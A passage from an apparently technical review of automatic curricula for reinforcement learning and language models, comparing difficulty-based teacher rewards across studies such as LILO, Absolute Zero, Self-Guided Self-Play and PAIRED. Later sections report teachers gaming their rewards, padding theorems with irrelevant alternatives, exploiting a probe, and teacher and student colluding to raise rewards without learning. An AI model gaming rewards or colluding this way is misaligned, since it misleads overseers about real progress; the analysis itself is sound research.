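| Puzzle | AMIGo's score | Best exploration bonus | Steps, full AMIGo | Steps, no teacher reward for solving the puzzle |
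|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, medium | 0.93 | 0.90 | 7 | 240 |
| Obstructed maze, medium | 0.92 | 0.94 | 8 | 50 |
| Obstructed maze, medium-hard | 0.83 | 0.88 | 320 | Never solved |
| Key corridor, hard | 0.54 | 0.23 | 140 | Never solved |
| Key corridor, harder | 0.44 | 0.00 | 300 | Never solved |
| Obstructed maze, hard | 0.17 | 0.00 | 370 | Never solved |

AMIGo was the only method to score on the two hardest puzzles, though it succeeded in only one run of five on the last one. Asymmetric self-play scored zero on all six puzzles.

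In the full system, the teacher shares the student's reward for solving the actual puzzle. It also earns a bonus for choosing tiles whose contents change from one episode to the next, which steers it towards doors and keys. When either reward was removed, the student never solved the four harder puzzles, as the last column shows. The threshold reward kept the goals challenging, but it did not by itself lead the student to the skills those puzzles require.

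The team also tried smoother rewards, which did worse. One version gave the teacher a reward of t/t* when the student reached a goal in t steps, fewer than the threshold t*. With t* at 20, a teacher could reliably earn 0.5 by setting 10-step goals, but would often earn nothing while searching for harder ones. With this reward, the student solved none of the six puzzles. The team found that teachers with smoother rewards often settled on goals that earned less than the maximum and did not help with the real task. Penalizing easy goals therefore seems to matter as much as rewarding hard ones.

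### Setter-solver and its three losses

Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, call the teacher the setter and the student the solver. They train the setter with three losses, each aimed at a different kind of bad goal:

- Validity favours goals like those that the solver has already reached.
- Feasibility favours goals with a requested chance of success, as estimated by a third network, the judge.
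- Coverage favours variety, which the team measured as the entropy of the setter's goals.

The validity, feasibility and coverage losses conflict with each other. The variety of the goals rose sharply at the start of training, then slowly declined as validity and feasibility gained influence. Variety alone is of little use, because a setter that ignores validity and feasibility proposes mostly tasks that even an expert could not do or that the solver cannot do yet. Without the coverage loss, the goals were less varied from the start, and their variety collapsed further later in training.

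The feasibility loss also depends on the judge, whose estimates of difficulty are unreliable until it has learned from the solver's results. The setter has to rely on these estimates early in training, but later it did produce goals of roughly the requested difficulty.

### Why the middle?

For a task that the student either passes or fails, there is a simple measure of how close it is to the middle. Let the reward r be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so r² = r, and the variance of the reward is

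E[r²] − E[r]² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

The variance, p(1 − p), is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) call this variance learnability and use it to choose questions for language models.

Many language models now learn to reason through group-based training. The model writes several answers to one question, say eight, and a program scores each as right (1) or wrong (0). An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update.

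In a mixed group, the size of the advantages depends on the success rate. With 2 right answers out of 8, as in the Actor-Curator example, the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, and their average square is

(2/8) × 0.75² + (6/8) × 0.25² = 0.1875 = 0.25 × 0.75,

which is p(1 − p) again.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm, also divides the advantages by their standard deviation. The average squared advantage is then 1 for every group with both right and wrong answers, so a question with one right answer in eight gets as much weight as one with four. Questions whose answers are all right or all wrong still get no weight. According to Foster and colleagues, several attempts to replicate a well-known reasoning model worked much better without this division.

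A simple model shows why goals of medium difficulty might be the best ones to practise. Suppose a student has one adjustable parameter, θ, and its success rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so a gradient step of size β raises the success rate by about β × p²(1 − p)². That increase is 0.0625β at a success rate of 50%, about 28 times the 0.0023β at 5%.

Real students have billions of parameters, and for them Foster and colleagues prove a weaker statement. Under certain assumptions about which quantities are uncorrelated,

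improvement from one step ≤ β × C × p(1 − p),

where C measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to its parameters. This is a ceiling. It guarantees that a question with low learnability teaches little, but a question with high learnability may teach little too. The abstract of the version that Foster and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference claims more, namely that the theory proves LILO maximises the expected improvement.

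### What LILO gained

At each step, LILO has the model answer each question in a random pool eight times, then trains the model on the quarter of the pool with the highest learnability. Foster and colleagues added LILO to three training algorithms, using models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

| Algorithm and training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps to match the best accuracy without LILO |
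|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, competition mathematics | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, school mathematics | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, competition mathematics | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, school mathematics | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, mixed mathematics | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The gains are consistent, though small in absolute terms. The last column counts training steps and leaves out the extra answers generated for questions that are then discarded. With PPO, each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so training with 2.5 times fewer steps was only about 2 times faster. With VinePPO, which already generates far more answers, the overhead was only about 2.5%.

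On school mathematics, the model eventually answered nearly 95% of its training questions correctly, so the random pool also ran short of medium-difficulty questions. Doubling the pool helped, but this works only while the dataset still contains enough of them.

### The coin keeps the top score

The random button's success rate stays at 50%, so its learnability stays at 0.25, the highest possible value. Foster and colleagues acknowledge the problem with a similar example, in which the model has to say how a coin has just landed. No student can do better than 50% on fresh flips, so the true gradient is zero, but the ceiling in their theorem is at its maximum.

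The coin also gets past the filter in group-based training. All eight guesses in a group match only about once in 128 groups, so nearly every group produces an update. Each update makes the result of the latest flip more likely to be guessed, but these changes cancel out over time and the student doesn't improve. If the dataset stores one recorded flip as the correct answer, the student can memorise it. The task's learnability then falls to zero, as if the student had mastered a skill.

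GoalGAN avoids the coin-flip goal only by assuming that if the robot can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. Florensa and colleagues call this assumption key to the method because the system keeps training on a goal until the robot masters it. A reward for signed progress does not need the assumption because it averages zero on the coin-flip goal, although individual measurements are noisy.

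Foster and colleagues saw a high score without much learning in a setting without coins. They took a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning and trained it further on the questions in its old dataset that still had high learnability. LILO found plenty of these questions, but the model barely improved. They suggest that the model may have run out of capacity, begun to overfit, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones. A teacher rewarded for p(1 − p) would have received nearly full reward throughout.

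### Which success rates are best?

The studies prefer different parts of the range.

| Study | Preferred tasks | What the student or teacher does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Florensa and colleagues | Success rate from 10% to 90%, all treated alike | Practises them |
| Campero and colleagues | Reached reliably, but in no fewer than t* steps | Practises them |
| Foster and colleagues | Success rate closest to 50% | Practises them |

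Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, favour harder problems. They score a problem with s successes in n attempts as

1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 if s is 0.

With eight attempts, one success scores 0.875, four score 0.5 and seven score 0.125. The idea is that one success proves the problem solvable, and any failures then show room for improvement. The expected score is highest for a problem with a true success rate of about 26%.

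The system draws its problems from programs with adjustable settings, such as the number of dice in a probability question. It keeps a list of promising combinations of settings and creates new ones by changing one setting at a time, mostly starting from combinations with success rates between 5% and 95%. The team ran each method four times, training a 4-billion-parameter model on dice questions for 500 steps each time.

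| Method | Accuracy on dice questions |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of settings, random choice | 31.9% |
| Fixed list, choice by the score | 31.2% |
| Growing list with changed settings, no use of the score | 47.1% |
| Growing list with changed settings, choice by the score | 62.5% |
| The same, with some random new settings | 71.8% |

On a fixed list the score made no difference, because the model soon learned all it could from the list. Once the system could create new settings, the score seemed to help a good deal, although the 47.1% figure varied widely between runs. The difficulty a teacher favours may matter less than its ability to supply harder problems once the student has mastered the old ones.

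Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared difficulty bands in *Question Begets Question*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student model to solve problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. In each of 20 rounds, a stronger model wrote variants of seed problems, and the student trained on 300 of the variants. The team ran this process three times, changing only the difficulty of the seeds, which they measured by how many of 16 attempts the student got right.

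| Seed problems | Accuracy on 60 new competition problems |
|---|---|
| Solved 8 to 15 times in 16 | 16.46% |
| Solved 1 to 15 times | 11.91% |
| Solved 1 to 7 times | 11.35% |
| No variants, training on 1,005 original problems | 11.53% |

Problems the student could mostly solve made much better seeds than harder ones. According to the team, this is because variants of hard problems are more often too hard for the student, so all the answers in a group are wrong and the student learns nothing.

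This is consistent with the preference for 50%, because the bands apply to the seeds, not to the variants used for practice. The system chose the variants that the student had solved closest to 8 times in 16, which is the p(1 − p) rule. A seed with an 80% solve rate may have variants near 50%, since the stronger model changes the structure of each problem and some variants turn out harder.

The result comes from only one training run per band. The team evaluated each final model three times with different random samples, so the small reported spreads, at most 0.45 points, reflect variation in the evaluation and leave out variation between training runs. The student with the hardest seeds led at first and reached 14.17% halfway through, then lost the gain. The eventual winner was still at 13.58% after four fifths of its training. A second run with each band would show whether its late rise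 is typical.

### What a few attempts can hide

All these methods estimate the success rate from a few attempts. If the true rate is p, the student fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n, and the task then looks impossible.

| True success rate | Looks impossible after 4 attempts | After 8 | After 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% |

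So after eight attempts each, two thirds of the tasks with a 5% success rate look the same as the bolted block. The student would need 59 attempts at each task to bring that share below 5%. Likewise, a task with a 95% success rate has a 66% chance of looking mastered after eight attempts.

GoalGAN estimates the success rate for most goals from four or fewer attempts. Any mixture of successes and failures in so few attempts gives a rate from 25% to 75%, so its 10% to 90% band simply selects goals with at least one success and one failure. Florensa and colleagues note that any lower limit between 0 and 25% and any upper limit between 75% and 100% would give basically the same labels. Their finding that the method is robust to the choice of limits is therefore weak evidence about which band is best.

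The harm from a misjudgement depends on what the system does next. In group-based training, a question that the student fails eight times would have contributed nothing to that update anyway, and LILO starts afresh at the next step. Faro and colleagues raise the priority of settings that the student has not tried for a while, so a misjudged setting eventually gets tried again. GoalGAN trains its generator to avoid goals that looked impossible, which can steer it away from goals the robot is about to master.

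Bao and colleagues' system is stricter. After each round, it permanently drops practised problems that the student solves in fewer than 8 of 16 attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 50% has a 40% chance of falling below that threshold, so the system drops many problems that belong in the medium-difficulty band.

Making only a few attempts per problem can also make a result look better than it is. To test whether the student had gained abilities beyond its curriculum, Bao and colleagues used 499 problems it had never solved before the variants, and its accuracy on them rose from 0% to 5.3%. But a problem that the student solves 5% of the time has a 44% chance of showing no success in 16 attempts. The student could probably solve some of the 499 occasionally from the start, and retesting the original student on them would show how much of the rise is real.

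### Learnable but not worth learning

A task can be learnable and still be a waste of practice. The robot arm could learn to push the block to a mark one centimetre to the left, then to another one centimetre further on, and so on across the table. The success rate for each new mark might start at a medium level and rise with practice, so these tasks would earn both a difficulty reward and a progress reward while the arm never practised stacking.

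Jenny Zhang and colleagues made this case against learning-progress curricula in their 2023 work on a system called OMNI. They proposed using a language model, which has learned much about what people find interesting, to pick the worthwhile tasks from the learnable ones. The curriculum then depends on the language model's judgement, and a teacher that writes its own tasks might learn to satisfy that judgement without writing worthwhile tasks.

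Foster and colleagues list the same gap among LILO's limitations, since learnability ignores whether a question is relevant to the final test. The issue hardly arises for GoalGAN, whose stated aim is to reach as many points as possible, with every point counting equally. It did matter for AMIGo, whose puzzles have a real objective. When the teacher got no share of the reward for solving the puzzle, it kept setting goals by difficulty, and the student never solved the four harder puzzles.

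## What do language models propose when they are rewarded for difficulty?

A teacher that points to tiles or coordinates can set only the kinds of goal its designer provided for, but a language model can write its own tasks as programs, theorems or plain English requests. It can make them hard in ways that have little to do with what the student needs to learn. Teachers rewarded for difficulty have written programs that sort a list of numbers before adding them up, which makes the programs harder to recognise. They have also hidden true statements among several irrelevant ones, which makes the true statements harder to prove.

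### A program as a question

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model as both teacher and student, without any problems written by people. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input, and the resulting output. The student sees part of this and has to supply the rest. In a deduction task, it predicts the output from the program and the input. In an abduction task, it finds an input that produces a given output. In an induction task, it sees a short message about the program and half of a set of input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also works for the other half.

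Suppose the teacher writes a program that squares a number and chooses 3 as the input. An executor, a program that runs code, returns 9. The student can then practise predicting the output or finding an input that produces it. In the second task, the executor also accepts −3, because its square is 9 too.

One round of training goes like this:

1. The teacher reads a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write a different one.
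2. The executor runs the new program. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The student attempts the task several times, and the executor marks each answer.
4. If a fraction s of the attempts succeed, the teacher earns 1 − s when s lies strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing otherwise.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the model for both roles.

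The second run in step 2 is meant to keep out random programs, but a program that returned one coin flip would still have a 50% chance of giving the same output twice and passing. Zhao and colleagues stopped at two runs to save computing time.

They describe the teacher's reward as a measure of how much the model should improve by practising the task. The formula contains only the current success rate, however, so it is a difficulty reward. It is the same score that Faro and colleagues used to choose among problems, and it favours harder tasks than p(1 − p) does. For a task with a true success rate p and n attempts, the teacher's average reward is

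(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

With 8 attempts per task, the teacher earns the most reward on average for tasks with a success rate of 26%, the same figure as for Faro and colleagues. With 64 attempts, that rate drops to about 6%, because the system less often mistakes a hard task for an impossible one. Measuring the success rate more accurately therefore pushes the teacher towards harder tasks.

The students improved on tests that did not closely resemble any of this practice. Zhao and colleagues averaged scores over three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters rose from 39.8 to 46.8, and a version specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model started from the same general-purpose model but trained on 57,000 curated problems. It scored 48.6, so the self-written tasks did slightly worse than the curated ones from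 the same starting point.

Little of this gain came from the difficulty reward. When the researchers stopped training the teacher and only prompted it for tasks, the general-purpose model still reached 45.4, keeping 5.6 of the 7.0 points it had gained. The teacher still changed in that experiment, because it shares a network with the student and changes whenever the student learns. Removing the earlier tasks from the teacher's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8. The researchers suspected that this made the tasks less varied.

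Other systems use similar rewards. R-Zero, also from 2025, pairs a teacher with a student and lets both improve without starting data, according to *Dr. Zero* (2026). *Dr. Zero* applies the idea to models that search for information. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) list R-Zero and Absolute Zero among the many systems that reward the teacher based only on how often the student succeeds. They argue that such teachers learn to exploit the reward if training lasts long enough.

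### What a verifier guarantees

The executor is a verifier that guarantees the recorded answer is right. If the student predicts 9, it earns its reward only if the program returns 9, however persuasive its explanation, and the teacher cannot supply a wrong answer key. In deduction and abduction tasks, the executor also rules out questions without an answer, much as Alice's demonstration rules out the bolted block. A deduction task has an answer because the executor has already computed the output, and an abduction task has one because the teacher's own input produces that output.

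The guarantee covers the program's behaviour but not the message that accompanies it. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) adapts the induction format and includes a task with an incorrect message. The program converts a whole number into a list of binary digits. According to the message, which nothing had checked, 0 should give a list containing one 0, but the program returns an empty list, as the executor correctly recorded. A student that follows the message will give the wrong output for 0, and the student in the experiment failed all eight attempts.

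An untrained teacher wrote that task by accident, and with no successes the task would have earned nothing under the rule in Absolute Zero. But that rule would favour messages that mislead the student most of the time. If the student succeeds seven times in eight with a clear message and one time in eight with a vague one, the vague message raises the teacher's reward from 0.125 to 0.875. Zhao and colleagues don't restrict what the message may contain. This exploit is a prediction from the formula.

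A proof checker has a similar gap. It confirms that a conclusion follows from the premises, but any conclusion follows from premises that contradict each other. A teacher could write "if n is less than 3 and greater than 5, then n is prime", and the checker would accept a proof based only on the contradiction. The task might still have a medium success rate if the student often missed the contradiction.

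There may be no program that can compute the answer to an ordinary mathematics problem. Wolf and colleagues had two other language models answer each problem twice, and kept the problem only if all four answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than a checked proof, because the models can make the same mistake. Requiring agreement also discards problems that are too hard for the two models, even if the student might have learned from them.

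None of these checks tests whether the task is worth learning. An executor can confirm a program's output whether or not the program is useful.

### A teacher rewarded for bad answers

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to everyday instructions, such as explaining something or planning a project, where no program can verify the answer. It relied instead on a reward model, a network trained to score answers roughly as people would. One language model with 3 billion parameters played both the teacher, which wrote the prompts, and the student, which answered them. The student's reward was the score of its answer, and the teacher's was minus the student's average score on the prompt.

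Suppose the teacher writes three prompts and the student's answers average 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Training compares each score with the overall average of 0.5, so the teacher becomes more likely to write prompts like the third and less likely to write prompts like the first. Unlike the teacher in Absolute Zero, this one keeps its reward when the student fails completely, so nothing in the formula discourages impossible tasks. The main safeguard was a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kuba and colleagues say this stopped the teacher from writing meaningless text that got low scores.

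Three sample prompts suggest that the reward leads the teacher to request tasks that may be impossible. After 500 rounds of training, the teacher asked how project work differs between Montessori and traditional classrooms. After 1,000 rounds, it requested instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it requested a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The student called each of the last two tasks extremely hard if not impossible, then sketched a solution anyway. The teacher's instructions had forbidden requests that a language model could not carry out. Three examples cannot establish a trend, but rewarding the teacher for low scores does create an incentive for such requests.

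In some experiments, the game eventually degenerated into what the team called "adversarial nonsense". In their example, the student learned to answer most prompts in Python code, whether or not that helped, because one reward model gave those answers high scores.

To prevent this, the team had the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7. It gave up to two points for the clarity of the instruction and up to five for the answer. The system added this quality score to both players' rewards, so the teacher earned

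quality score − reward model's score,

averaged over the student's answers. Kuba and colleagues found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The formula still has an odd incentive. Since most of the quality score depends on the answer, the teacher earns most from prompts where its two judges disagree, one liking the student's answers and the other disliking them.

The team compared the trained models with the original on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for which another language model picks the better of two answers. The original model would win a third of the comparisons against itself and tie or lose the rest.

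| Training | Win rate, starting from the original model | Win rate, starting after training on human-written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human-written instructions | 40.9% | 40.9% (no further training) |
| Self-play, reward for low scores only | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play starting from the original model nearly matched training on human-written instructions. For a model that had already had that training, self-play made it slightly worse when the teacher was rewarded only for low scores, but improved it when the teacher had the quality score. Most of that improvement came from open-ended conversation, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Results got worse on another part of the benchmark, made up of typical chatbot requests, which the team attributed to the orderly style of the teacher's prompts.

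### Theorems full of alternatives

Bailey and colleagues studied the same problem in a setting where answers are easy to verify. In their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, the student is a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics whose compiler checks every step. The system starts with 3,323 target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. The researchers had first removed theorems that other models could prove easily or that appeared to be false.

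In each round, the teacher reads every target the student has not yet solved and writes one related but easier theorem for each. The student attempts every target and every new theorem eight times. It then trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems it solved in at most half of its attempts.

The teacher's reward is a product of two scores, R_solve × R_guide. If the student proves a fraction s of its attempts, then

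- R_solve = 0 if s is 0 or among the highest 30% of success rates in the batch;
- R_solve = 1 − s otherwise.

The other score comes from the Guide, a third copy of the model, which the system does not train during self-play. It rates how useful the new theorem is for proving the target (0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (0 to 4), and whether it has unnecessary premises (0 or 1). A complexity of 3 or 4 makes R_guide zero. Otherwise,

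R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

or zero if that sum is negative. For example, a theorem that the student proves in two of eight attempts has an R_solve of 0.75. If the Guide rates its relevance at 4 and its complexity at 1 and finds no redundant premises, R_guide is 6 and the product is 4.5. If its conclusion is a string of unrelated alternatives, the product is zero however well its difficulty suits the student.

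When the researchers removed the Guide and rewarded the teacher with R_solve alone, its theorems degenerated. Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have an "or" in their conclusion, but the share among the teacher's theorems rose to over 80% according to one part of the paper and near 100% according to another. Conclusions also grew to almost ten times the usual length. The collapse came after about 4 million attempted proofs, so a shorter experiment would have missed it.

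Adding alternatives with "or" is an easy way for the teacher to adjust a theorem's difficulty. Suppose the student can always prove that n² + n is even, so this theorem earns the teacher nothing. The teacher could instead propose that, for every whole number n, "n² + n is a perfect square, or n² + n + 1 is divisible by 7, or n² + n is even". The statement is still true because its last part is. But the student now has to work out which part to prove, and if it succeeds in only two of eight attempts, the teacher earns 0.75. The student has practised searching through a list but has learned no new mathematics about n² + n. This invented example fits the long lists of alternatives that Bailey and colleagues found.

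With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions and the length of conclusions stayed close to those of the target theorems. That alone is not strong evidence that the Guide recognises good problems, because its final instructions penalise conclusions with several alternatives. The researchers wrote those instructions after a long test run in which they repeatedly looked for flaws in the teacher's theorems and told the Guide to mark them down. The number of target theorems that the student solves is a more independent test.

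### A large collapse and a small loss

To compare the versions over the long run, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once. After C attempted proofs, the curve gives

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the share at the start, A is the level that the curve eventually approaches, C_mid is the number of attempts at which it is halfway there, and B sets how sharply it rises. The fitted final level A was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it.

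The 1.6-point gap is about as large as its estimated uncertainty. When the team refitted the full system's curve 100 times, each time using a random half of the data, A varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the other curve is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is √2 × 1.1, or about 1.6 points. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs. The full system was ahead throughout training, but the curves count every target ever solved, so an early lead tends to last.

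So the experiment is good evidence that a difficulty reward can ruin a teacher's tasks, but much weaker evidence that the ruined tasks hold the student back. The student kept attempting the real targets in every round, and it had already benefited from several million attempts before the collapse. The harm to the student might be greater in a longer run, or in a system with no target theorems to fall back on.

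The other experiments changed what the teacher read and whether it learned.

| Version | Teacher reads an unsolved target | Teacher's reward | Targets solved in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Difficulty × Guide's score | 67.1% (fitted) |
| No Guide | Yes | Difficulty | 65.5% (fitted) |
| Frozen teacher | Yes | None, as it does not learn | Fewer than without the Guide |
| No targets | No | Difficulty | No better than with no teacher |
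| No teacher | – | – | About 7% below the full system |

The two middle comparisons are more informative than the one with the Guide. The version without the Guide and the version without targets used the same reward, but only in the former did the teacher write each theorem for a particular unsolved target. Self-play clearly helped when the prompt included a target. When it didn't, the teacher still produced many theorems of suitable difficulty, but they did not improve the student's performance on the targets. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the teacher a target, which is information the difficulty reward does not provide.

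The frozen teacher could not learn to exploit its reward, but its theorems stopped being useful as the student improved. The student mastered the kinds of theorem this teacher could write, so each round contained fewer that were still worth practising. Even the teacher that filled its theorems with alternatives did better than the frozen one. In Absolute Zero, not training the teacher reduced performance only slightly, but that teacher shared a network with the student, so it kept changing as the student trained.

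The full system clearly outperformed reinforcement learning on the targets alone. After 6.3 million attempts, its student had solved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. The full system also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the student without a teacher never solved. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the researchers selected theorems that one particular run had failed to solve, and a second run without a teacher might have solved some of them too.

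The team also found that the student trained on more of the new theorems for a target as it got closer to solving that target. This could happen because the theorems were stepping stones, or because the student was improving at a whole area of mathematics and would have started to solve both the easier theorems and the target anyway, so the pattern does not show that the theorems helped the student solve the target.

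### When the student stops varying its answers

A difficulty reward also depends on the student giving varied answers. If the student writes the same proof in all eight attempts at a theorem, the compiler accepts all eight or rejects all eight. When this happens for every theorem, every success rate is 0% or 100%, and the teacher gets no reward, whatever theorems it writes.

Something close to this happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the student with CISPO, a group-based algorithm similar to GRPO. The entropy of the student's answers fell quickly, success rates clustered at 0% and 100%, and the teacher stopped learning. The final result was almost the same as without a teacher. With their usual algorithm, which trains only on correct proofs of the harder problems, the student's answers stayed varied and the teacher could keep learning.

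The collapse also makes success rate an unreliable measure of difficulty. A student that always tries the same method can fail to prove a theorem in eight attempts even though a slightly different method would work. The teacher then cannot distinguish that theorem from a false one, because the success rate is zero for both.

### Replacing the student with a probe

Each of these rewards requires the student to attempt every proposed task several times. One attempt at a software repair can take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activity whether a task will be suitably difficult.

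An untrained teacher first wrote a collection of tasks, and the student attempted each one, usually eight times. A task was labelled useful if the student solved it one, two or three times. A frozen copy of the teacher then read each task, and the probe learned to predict the label from that copy's internal activity. During training, the teacher received the probe's score for a valid task and −0.2 for an invalid one. Because the probe reads the frozen copy, the teacher can raise its score only by changing the task, not by changing its own internal activity.

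The probes' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on useful tasks and on other tasks, was only 59% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. They still changed what the teachers wrote. The researchers measured the results with real attempts, not with the probes' own scores.

| Tasks | Student | Useful tasks before training | Useful tasks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program induction | 3 billion parameters | 10.1% | 20.0% |
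| Program induction | 7 billion parameters | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics | 3 billion parameters | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | 7 billion parameters | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Software repair, unfamiliar projects | 27 billion parameters | 9.8% | 19.6% |

On program induction with the smaller student, a teacher rewarded for real attempts reached only 14.0%, after 53,664 attempts. The probe needed 22,592 attempts, all before the teacher's training began. One likely reason is that most tasks received the same reward of zero from real attempts, whereas the probe's score could still rank them.

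A task counts as "useful" here if the student solves it occasionally. The student stayed fixed, so these results do not show whether it would learn anything from the tasks. One task counted as useful is a program that sorts a list, calculates running totals and returns the last one. The result is just the sum of the list, which is stated in the accompanying message. This task really was hard for the student, which solved it in two of eight attempts, so a perfect probe would have rewarded it too.

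In software repair, the teacher introduces a bug into a real Python project, and the student has to fix it. A bug is valid only if it makes at least one existing test fail. A solution always exists because the original code passes the tests. On unfamiliar projects, the outcomes for valid bugs changed as follows.

| Student's result | Before training (61 bugs) | After training (148 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
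| Fixed the bug every time | 72.1% | 19.6% |
| Fixed it sometimes | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Never fixed it | 18.0% | 60.8% |

The share of useful bugs doubled, although the first figure represents only 6 bugs and the team trained the teacher only once. The bigger change was a shift from bugs the student always fixed to bugs it never fixed. The student attempted each bug only two or three times, so some of those in the last row probably had a low but useful success rate. Even so, the probe seems to have steered the teacher away from easy bugs better than from those that were too hard.

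The teachers exploited the probe. On program induction with the smaller student, the most common topic made up 32% of the tasks before training. After training, sorting and ordering made up about 74%. Around 91% of the trained teacher's tasks were valid but only 20% were useful, so about seven in ten were working programs of the wrong difficulty. The teacher had found a family of tasks that the probe scored highly and kept writing more of them, which Wolf and colleagues describe as a standard failure of optimising a stand-in for the real goal. In mathematics with the larger student, however, the most common topic became less dominant.

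They tried several remedies on the induction tasks for the smaller student.

| Teacher's reward for a valid task | Useful tasks | Share of the most common topic |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained teacher) | 10.1% | 32% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 74% |
| The lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 69% |
| A corrective probe alone | 1.8% | 99.9% of valid tasks |
| The lower score of the first probe and a corrective probe | 15.3% | 32% |

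The researchers trained a corrective probe to reject valid tasks that the first probe had wrongly scored as useful. When it was the only reward, the teacher's tasks collapsed in a different way. The teacher stopped writing sorting tasks and switched almost entirely to easy text-editing exercises, and the student solved 88.6% of all the teacher's tasks on every attempt. When a task had to score well on both the first probe and a corrective one, the teacher kept about half of the original gain and its topics were as varied as before training. The last two rows come from single runs, and the researchers tried only one round of correction. A teacher trained for longer might find tasks that both probes misjudge.

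## Can the teacher and the student collude?

A teacher and a student collude when their joint behaviour raises their rewards without making the student more capable. They don't need to plan this or agree to it. If the same useless behaviour raises both rewards, both learners will drift towards it.

The invented numbers below show how much the teacher's reward depends on the formula. The table gives the return, or total reward, that a strong and a weak student each collect on three tasks. The last three columns give the teacher's reward under three different formulas.

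| Task | Strong student | Weak student | Rule A: weak student's return | Rule B: its negative | Rule C: strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under rule A, the teacher picks the trivial task. This is the simplest form of collusion, because the teacher and the weak student both get full reward while the student learns nothing. Rule B removes this shared incentive, but the teacher then picks the impossible task, because a reward of 0 is better than −0.4. Under rule C, the teacher picks the learnable task because it is the only one on which the two students differ.

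### A second student on the teacher's side

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned rule C into a system called PAIRED. A developer supplies an environment with adjustable settings, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and the teacher chooses the settings. Two students, called the protagonist and the antagonist, then attempt the same maze. The protagonist is the student the developer wants to train, and the antagonist is deliberately allied with the teacher.

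If θ stands for the settings and U^θ(π) for the return of a student with policy π, the teacher's reward is

Regret^θ(π_P, π_A) = U^θ(π_A) − U^θ(π_P),

where P is the protagonist and A the antagonist. The antagonist earns the same reward as the teacher, and the protagonist earns its negative. Regret properly means the gap between the protagonist and the best possible policy, so the antagonist stands in for a perfect student that nobody has.

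If the teacher walls off the goal, both students get 0 and so does the teacher. It earns more from any maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. If students earn more for reaching the goal sooner, the teacher earns the most from the easiest such maze. Suppose the antagonist earns 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one, while the protagonist fails in both. The teacher then gets 0.9 from the short maze and 0.6 from the long one. Once the protagonist can solve the short maze, the teacher has to build a harder one.

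In the main experiment, the teacher placed the student, the goal and then the obstacles on a grid, one at a time. The students saw only part of the maze. The routes through PAIRED's mazes gradually got longer, and its protagonist learned to solve longer mazes than students trained on random layouts or by a teacher using rule B. Dennis and colleagues then tested the students on mazes designed by a person.

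| Training | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random layouts | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher that earns the negative of the student's return | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, so PAIRED's advantage is clear. However, its student still failed more often than it succeeded.

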